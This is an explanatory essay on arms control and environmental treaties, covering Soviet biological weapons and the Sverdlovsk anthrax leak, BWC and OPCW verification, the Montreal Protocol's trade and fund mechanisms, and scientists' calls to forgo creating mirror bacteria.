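### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

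In 1973, a year after signing the convention, Soviet leaders began to set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker and secretly developed biological weapons. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in *Biohazard* (1999). By his account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and the whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of dried anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The army also kept smallpox virus ready for use after the World Health Organization had eradicated the disease.

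These numbers are one insider's recollection, but another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told British intelligence a similar story after he defected in 1989. Western visitors also later saw the huge fermenters at Stepnogorsk. No other country is known to have built a biological weapons programme of this size, and the Soviet Union built most of it while the treaty was in force.

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when people in the city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, while the convention's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists believed them, since people do catch anthrax that way, and the convention gave no one the right to inspect the site.

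President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army was responsible, and a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported at least 66 deaths. The team mapped where each victim had been in the daytime, and most of these places lay in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

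It took 13 years and the collapse of the Soviet Union to settle a question that a few doctors with a map and weather records could have answered in weeks. Secrecy also fed suspicion on the Soviet side, where Alibek and his colleagues assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation and found that the Americans had stopped. Fear of an American programme was probably not the only motive for the Soviet one, but for 20 years nobody had a way to relieve that fear.

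Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The American government still believes Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### The collapse of the inspection protocol in 2001

After these discoveries, members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, most secure laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations anywhere.

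In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that further changes would not make it acceptable. He argued that visits to declared sites would not catch a cheat, who was unlikely to make weapons there, and that a clean report might create false confidence. He said the visits could also expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence. He also objected that Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on the export of biological equipment.

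Supporters replied that nobody had expected certainty. A state with a large programme would have had to lie in its declarations and again during visits, and investigators could have gone to a place like Sverdlovsk. They also complained that American negotiators had themselves insisted on many of the limits that weakened the draft. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small germ plant from parts bought on the open market. The government called both projects defensive, but showing them to inspectors would have been awkward.

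Iraq provided evidence for both sides. From 1991, UN inspectors there had wider powers than the protocol would have given, yet they needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. Their best clue was trade records showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. The American argument therefore seems sound for a small hidden laboratory, but it is weaker for a programme like Biopreparat, because the Soviet Union would have had to explain dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff to inspectors.

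### The present talks and the American AI proposal

Members did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In February 2026, CBW Events reported a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to study compliance and verification. But governments disagree about that group's task. Some insist that every verification measure must be legally binding, while others would accept a mix of binding and non-binding measures. The United States wanted the group to consider only the ban and the duty to destroy stocks, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

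Delegates had agreed about 75 per cent of the draft report, at least informally, by the end of the February session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at 93.5 per cent after the August session. Most of the paragraphs on verification are now settled. The draft would also set up a body to advise on new science and another to organise aid between members. But all of this is provisional, and if the whole report fails, its parts bind nobody. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

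The group works by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, and their ministers agreed shortly before the August session to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States also held out on several points, including whether the aid fund could take money from donors such as the European Union. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as still deeply contested, as they were in 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

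Members of the Biological Weapons Convention rely on voluntary yearly reports about their laboratories and vaccine plants, and nobody checks these reports. CBW Events (2025) counted a record 117 members that had sent one in for 2025, but more than a third of the membership had not.

The American attitude seemed to change on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, valued the speech mainly as a political signal and reported that no expert saw how AI alone could close the verification gap. The same equipment and methods can make a medicine or a weapon, so software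 that analysed them would have the same difficulty as a human inspector in determining their purpose.

Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-standing observer of the meetings, found no background document, and the United States sent no working paper to the December 2025 session. Instead it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not reach verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. CBW Events (2025) took his presence as a sign of political attention, though many points remained open. When the August 2026 session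 began, the only working paper was from Iran. On the first day, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

### How the chemical inspectors work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its 193 members promise never to make, hold or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. It has about 500 staff, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people.

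This convention also defines weapons by purpose. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) gives a recent example of why that is useful. Researchers at a drug company adapted their software to search for poisons, and it generated thousands of molecules resembling the nerve agent VX, many predicted to be more toxic than VX itself. Few appear on any official list, but anyone who made one as a weapon would still break the treaty.

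For everyday inspection, however, the negotiators did write lists. They sorted the most important chemicals into three schedules according to how much civilian industry needs them:

| | What it covers | Examples | Main limits and reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Weapons agents and close ingredients with almost no other use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection |
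| **Schedule 2** | Chemicals with modest civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants report above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year |

Large plants that make other organic chemicals must report too, because many could switch to making weapons. Each government collects its companies' reports and sends a declaration to The Hague.

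In a *routine inspection*, a team visits a declared plant to check whether its equipment and records match the declaration. The inspectors may take samples and test them for scheduled chemicals. The company gets two to five days' notice at most plants and can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The OPCW makes about 240 of these visits in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so many go years between visits. The visits mainly prevent a cheat from taking the easiest course, which is to make weapons in an existing plant.

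To deal with secret plants, the convention allows *challenge inspections*, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But the state can negotiate over what the inspectors see and keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That would give its officials time to clean up, though traces of nerve agent are hard to remove completely.

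In 1984 Vice-President George Bush proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, and many officials assumed that the Soviet Union would refuse. After it accepted the principle in 1987, American generals and intelligence agencies began to worry that inspections would expose their own secrets, and in 1991 the United States called for more limited inspections instead.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might find nothing, and could expect a request in return. Acting without an inspection can be worse. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying that a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. It never produced convincing evidence that the factory had made the ingredient. Sudan had not yet joined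 the convention, so nobody could have sent a challenge team.

### Stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and OPCW inspectors watched all of it being destroyed. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline, because safe destruction was slow and expensive and people living near the depots objected to incinerators. Few arms control agreements have eliminated so much of a weapon that armies already held.

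Syria is the convention's worst failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, but under an American-Russian plan Syria instead joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which foreign ships took away for destruction. It had not declared everything. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on rebel towns from 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing about 90 people. Chlorine was especially hard to control because every country needs it to clean water. The convention's schedules of controlled chemicals don't list it, though using it as a weapon is illegal.

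The OPCW sent fact-finding teams, and a joint body with the UN found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed renewing that body's mandate. OPCW decisions do not require unanimity, so its members could still act. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step stopped the government from hiding weapons. After the government fell in December 2024, its successors let inspectors back in, and the OPCW said more than 100 sites might need checking.

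Russia's case began six months after it had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess died in July after coming across the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In November 2019 members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia from a related substance in 2020. OPCW laboratories confirmed the findings of British and German chemists in both cases, and Russia denied the accusations. It lost its seat on the executive council in 2023, but no member asked for a challenge inspection.

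In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian forces in Ukraine were increasingly using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to a press report reprinted by IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. The Kremlin called such accusations baseless.

### How much the inspectors explain

The treaty without inspectors has the better record on use in war. Apart from disputed reports from Rhodesia in the late 1970s, no government is known to have used biological weapons in war since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, while Syria made dozens of chemical attacks after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The usefulness of the weapons explains this difference better than the treaties do. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable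 and may infect the attacker. Japan used them in China, so Lewis goes too far in claiming that the only uses have been two small attacks by private groups. But Japanese troops also fell ill from their own germs, which supports his main point.

Masks and protective suits make gas much less effective against a modern army, so the great powers gave up little by renouncing it. Syria used gas on people who had no masks. A future pathogen that an attacker could aim, or vaccinate its own side against, would remove much of the restraint that Lewis describes. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping such weapons rare. The convention may well have made them more shameful, but Nixon renounced them before it existed, for military reasons.

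Inspectors deserve more credit for the destruction of chemical stockpiles, though not all of it. In 1985, eight years before the convention was signed, Congress ordered the American army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and foreign governments paid for part of the destruction of Russia's. But neither country would easily have destroyed its whole stockpile without seeing the other do the same.

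Industry's interests partly explain why only one treaty has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe note that specialised military units handle both kinds of weapon, while the related civilian technologies are used throughout the economy, so the main secrets at risk are commercial. Chemical companies helped to design the inspections and tested them at their own plants. They also stood to lose sales if their countries stayed out of the convention, because it restricts trade with non-members. American producers warned in 1997 that they could lose $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. Drug companies had no such incentive in 2001. A chemical inspector can test for sarin without learning much about how a plant makes pesticide, but a drug maker's valuable secret may be the microbe itself, which an inspector could take away on a swab.

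The main difference between chemical and biological weapons is how much an attacker needs. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so an inspectorate can set thresholds and ignore smaller amounts. Less than a gram of anthrax spores killed 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and no useful threshold could be set that low. Chemical inspections have the same weakness when an attacker needs only a few grams, as the Salisbury poisoners did.

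Russia's record under the two treaties fits this explanation. It built a vast biological weapons programme under the treaty without inspectors. Under the chemical convention, which has them, it destroyed 40,000 tonnes of agent but apparently kept enough for assassinations. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union started Biopreparat at the height of its power, while Russia joined the chemical convention when it was poor and wanted Western help. Inspectors in the 1970s would probably have missed some of the Soviet laboratories, but they would still have made it much harder to pass off a 300-tonne anthrax plant as a drug factory. Soviet visits to American sites might also have convinced men like Alibek, 15 years earlier, that there was no American programme to match.

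## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest case for optimism about international cooperation. Every country has joined it, and they have almost stopped using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The negotiators had a great advantage over those who dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological arms, because nobody could use the ozone-depleting chemicals as weapons. Armed forces used some of them, mainly halons for putting out fires in tanks and aircraft, but giving them up did not make a country easier to attack.

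### From a prediction to a worldwide ban

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids.

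In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Since CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

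Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the chemical companies disputed the theory. American consumers began to boycott spray cans anyway. In *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), the advocacy group IGSD counts this boycott as the start of the CFC phase-out. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, but other uses kept growing.

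In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. No one had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the research flights that largely settled the question were still under way that month.

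Later meetings went much further:

| Meeting | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs and freeze halons |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000, or by 2010 in poorer countries, and set up a fund to help them |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs in rich countries by the end of 1995, and limit HCFCs, a milder substitute |
| Montreal, 2007 | End HCFCs sooner |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later substitute, by 80 to 85 per cent by the 2030s and 2040s |

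HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Kigali Amendment made the Montreal Protocol a climate treaty as well.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

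The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and one scientist estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak level of 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

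The most serious remaining problem is the protocol's legal exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. The exemption exists because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would leak and that their use as raw materials would decline. That use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals leak, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. If nothing changes, they expect chlorine and bromine outside the polar regions to return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. Ozone outside the polar regions should recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

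### How the terms made countries want to join

A country that keeps using CFCs avoids the cost of replacing them and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. This is called free riding. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that an environmental treaty has to be *self-enforcing* because nobody can force a country to join or stop it from leaving. This means that no member should be able to do better by leaving, and no outsider by joining.

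Suppose there are ten similar countries. A country that replaces CFCs pays $100 million and brings all ten countries, including itself, $30 million each in benefits. If all ten do it, each gains $200 million, but a country that acts alone loses $70 million.

A treaty among four of them would hold. Each member gains $20 million, and if one left, the other three would stop cutting too, because each would get only $90 million for the $100 million it spends. In a treaty among five, each member would gain $50 million by staying but $120 million by leaving, because the other four would keep cutting. The treaty therefore stops at four members, even in a world of a hundred countries. In practice free trade makes things worse, because factories can move to countries outside the treaty and export from there, which economists call *leakage*.

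The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the chemicals, and in products that contain them, between members and non-members. Barrett's later model, which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise, includes such a ban. Suppose this trade is worth $20 million to a country for each partner it has. A country that joins pays $70 million after counting its own benefit, and loses its trade with every country still outside. A country that stays out loses its trade with every member. In millions of dollars, its choice looks like this:

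| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 70 + 140 = 210 | 40 | Stay out |
| 6 of 9 | 70 + 60 = 130 | 120 | Stay out |
| 7 of 9 | 70 + 40 = 110 | 140 | Join |
| 9 of 9 | 70 + 0 = 70 | 180 | Join |

A country no longer gains by staying out once seven of the others have joined. If five or six have joined, the trade ban favours joining, but by less than the $70 million that joining costs. If four or fewer have, the ban discourages joining. The ban thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which each country needs assurance that enough others will join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, confirm that linking trade to such a problem can achieve no more than this. It is still a large improvement because states are, in Barrett's (2016)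 words, "very bad at enforcement" but "very good" at coordination.

To assure countries that enough others would join, the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989. The United States, western Europe and Japan dominated the market, so countries outside the protocol had few customers from the start, and fewer as more countries joined. The threat to restrict trade with outsiders was also credible, because doing so would protect members from leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the protocol. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members never had to carry out the threat.

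Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators, so a threat alone would have seemed unfair to them. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra cost of switching. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. In the example above, if a fund pays the $100 million for a country, that country will join once four others have joined, instead of seven. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed on the fund. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to make the cuts but had to reach the same end point as everyone else.

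Members can also tighten the protocol without negotiating a new one. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and which substitutes work. Members can then vote to bring forward the deadline for phasing out a chemical already on the list. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the new deadline binds all members without fresh ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1998 members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times. In the talks on biological weapons, by contrast, a single government can block any change.

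### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that someone was apparently making CFC-11, a gas once used to blow insulating foam, despite a worldwide ban since 2010. Its concentration in the air was still falling, but more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. Montzka's team calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, higher than in the decade before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source had to be in the north.

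That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from two islands downwind of China, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, to confirm the source. Instruments there recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain parts of the mainland. The researchers ran weather models backwards to see where that air had been, and traced the extra gas mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global increase, and no station was well placed to find the source of the rest.

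Chinese officials inspected foam makers and shut illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly the level of ten years earlier. Most of the fall came from eastern China.

The violation did little harm because it ended quickly. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* finds that the extra gas released by then probably had a very small effect. However, foam leaks its gas over many years. If the factories had put most of their CFC-11 into foam and taken another ten years to stop, they would have delayed recovery by about two years.

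CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect the cheating from other countries' territory and publish the evidence without exposing military secrets. Few arms control inspectors can expect conditions this good. Even so, the scientists took about five years and depended on a small number of stations. The WMO now warns that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

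### Whether substitutes did most of the work

A sceptic can say that the treaty succeeded because it required little of the countries that joined. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the danger was easy to explain, scientists agreed about its causes, reasonable substitutes existed, and for most countries the benefits exceeded the costs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and give it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States, the largest user of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

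The companies that made CFCs had their own reasons to help, since the ban created a market for substitutes that they were best placed to make. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the protocol required it, so the treaty largely recorded what they would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion.

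Companies that expect a ban have reason to prepare for it, so the early cuts do not settle the question. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. The prospect of limits was therefore part of why substitutes existed. Self-interest explains the first American cuts well, but not why China and India gave up a cheap gas just as millions of their people were buying a first refrigerator. The fund and the trade terms were probably decisive there. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable" but still thinks the treaty's design mattered a great deal.

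### Why climate treaties have achieved less

The same governments have had much less success with greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average, and only for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no limits. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing to accept a strict limit for that period. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol had by then reduced greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because CFCs also warm the planet.

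Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the agreement sets no penalty for missing it. The United States left for the second time in January 2026 and faced no trade penalty under the agreement. The world released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025, up from roughly 23 billion in 1990.

Copying Montreal's trade ban would be difficult. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and making two identical products may have caused very different emissions. The Montreal negotiators faced a similar problem when they planned to ban goods made with CFCs as well as those containing them, and they dropped the idea after experts found it impractical. Barrett adds that severe trade penalties might start a trade war, and that governments might not dare to impose them. Replacing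 fossil fuels also costs far more than replacing CFCs, and oil and coal companies do not usually own the alternatives.

In 2008 Barrett therefore proposed dividing the climate problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. He suggested a treaty on the Montreal model for HFCs and two other groups of industrial gases. Eight years later the Kigali Amendment did this for HFCs, and it bans trade in them with non-members from 2033. According to WMO, the amendment had 164 members by September 2025. It should prevent 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Carbon dioxide, which causes most of the warming, still has no agreement of this kind.

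## Mirror life: restraint before the technology exists

*Mirror life* would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. It does not exist yet, so nobody depends on it, whereas refrigerators all over the world already depended on CFCs by the time governments limited them. In December 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had hoped to make a mirror organism, warned that nobody should make one.

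### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but you cannot turn one to match the other. Chemists call this property *chirality*, or handedness. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides.

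A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own it should work as well as an ordinary bacterium, because mirror enzymes would fit mirror DNA just as ordinary enzymes fit ordinary DNA. Evolution could not produce one, because a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once. Somebody would have to build it in a laboratory.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but the immune system normally kills them. It recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and its cells cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to one another, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium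 might therefore multiply unchecked inside the body, which could be fatal even if it were not specially adapted to infect people. Other animals and plants could have the same weakness.

Outside the body, viruses and amoebae kill large numbers of bacteria. The viruses could not infect a mirror cell, because its machinery could not read their genes, and many amoebae might be unable to digest it. The mirror cell might struggle to find food, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. But *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too. Genetic engineers could also enable it to eat ordinary glucose.

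Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most existing antibiotics would not work against them, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Drug companies could develop new ones for people, but nobody could treat all the wild plants and animals.

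Two large obstacles remain. Chemists cannot yet make mirror versions of all the parts a cell needs, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

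### The warning of December 2024

The warning in *Science* had 38 authors, two of them Nobel laureates, from countries including China, India, Japan, Britain and the United States. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied it. Most of the authors had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk, and some had made building them a long-term goal. Public money had supported such work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

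The authors recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe. They rejected even one that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory, because it might evolve to survive without it, and anyone who obtained the organism could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They also wanted to stop people from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.

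They did not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. These molecules can make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes don't break them down easily. Etelcalcetide, a medicine for kidney patients, already consists mostly of mirror-form amino acids. Mirror bacteria might produce such molecules cheaply, but chemists can make them in other ways. They also supported most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. In their view, society would give up very little by never making mirror bacteria.

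### Doubts about the danger and the line

Some specialists think the warning goes further than the evidence. At a workshop of the US National Academies, individual speakers said it was too early to choose measures against the risk and suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that reproduces. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

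The claim about immunity is the least certain part of the biology. Immune systems tell the body's own cells from invaders partly by the sugars on cell surfaces. The handedness of these sugars varies between species, so immune systems may be better prepared for mirror molecules than the warning suggests. The biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that laboratories could test this without making anything dangerous. He and a colleague have simulated how existing antibiotics would act on mirror bacteria and found that few would work.

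The sharpest practical dispute is over the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that assembles proteins by following genetic instructions. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine in a test tube, without a living cell. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium, and WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should make one. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, working in Hangzhou, produced the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome, but a complete one would also need about 50 proteins. Neither of them co-wrote the warning. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if it never went into a cell.

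A ban on complete mirror organisms is easy to define, but it would apply only at a late stage, when a determined group might be a few steps from making one. A ban on mirror ribosomes would keep permitted research much further from a mirror organism, but would sacrifice some medical benefits. The United States and Russia faced a similar choice when they decided whether to limit missiles or the factories that made them. With mirror life, however, nobody can expect to be able to tighten the rules after a violation.

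### From a pledge to official rules

In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering 50 years earlier. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

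In June nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Many felt that self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Scientists met again in Manchester and planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

Official bodies responded more unevenly. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, but Britain's main public funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that progress could lower the cost of making mirror life and widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad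 idea'*). The board also called for a global forum to set red lines, according to Ecoticias.

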